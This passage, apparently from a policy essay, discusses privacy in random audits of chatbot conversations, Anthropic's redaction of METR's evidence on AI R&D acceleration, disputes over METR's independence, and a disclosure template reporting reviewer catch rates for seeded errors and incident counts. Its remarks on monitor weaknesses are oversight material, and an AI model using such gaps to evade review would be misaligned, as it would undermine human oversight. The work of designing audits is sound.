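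Privacy is a harder problem, since people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify users even after a company has removed names. A random audit is in one way more intrusive than reviewing flagged conversations, because it exposes people who have done nothing to attract attention. But it requires very few conversations. For example, an auditor might read 2,000 out of 10 million, or 1 in 5,000. Companies could ask users for permission, though the users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people discussing suicide may be among the least likely to agree. For such topics, an automated reviewer might have to produce the figures, with people checking its accuracy only on conversations whose users had consented.

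The objection to disclosing evidence is that it would help competitors or attackers. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

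People disagree about how much trust is reasonable. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements they cannot inspect.

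The template asks for much less information than METR saw. A company can report a catch rate and its interval without revealing how it trains its models or describing which seeded errors its reviewer missed. Exposure can be commercially sensitive, but a company could publish it as a percentage of the previous quarter's figure. An attacker might learn something from a low catch rate, so it would be sensible to fix weaknesses before publishing them.

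Companies may also fear that those that search most thoroughly for incidents will appear the least safe. Publishing the size of the search next to the result reduces that risk. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four when it expanded its search to about 3,400 times as many records, and its report includes both figures.
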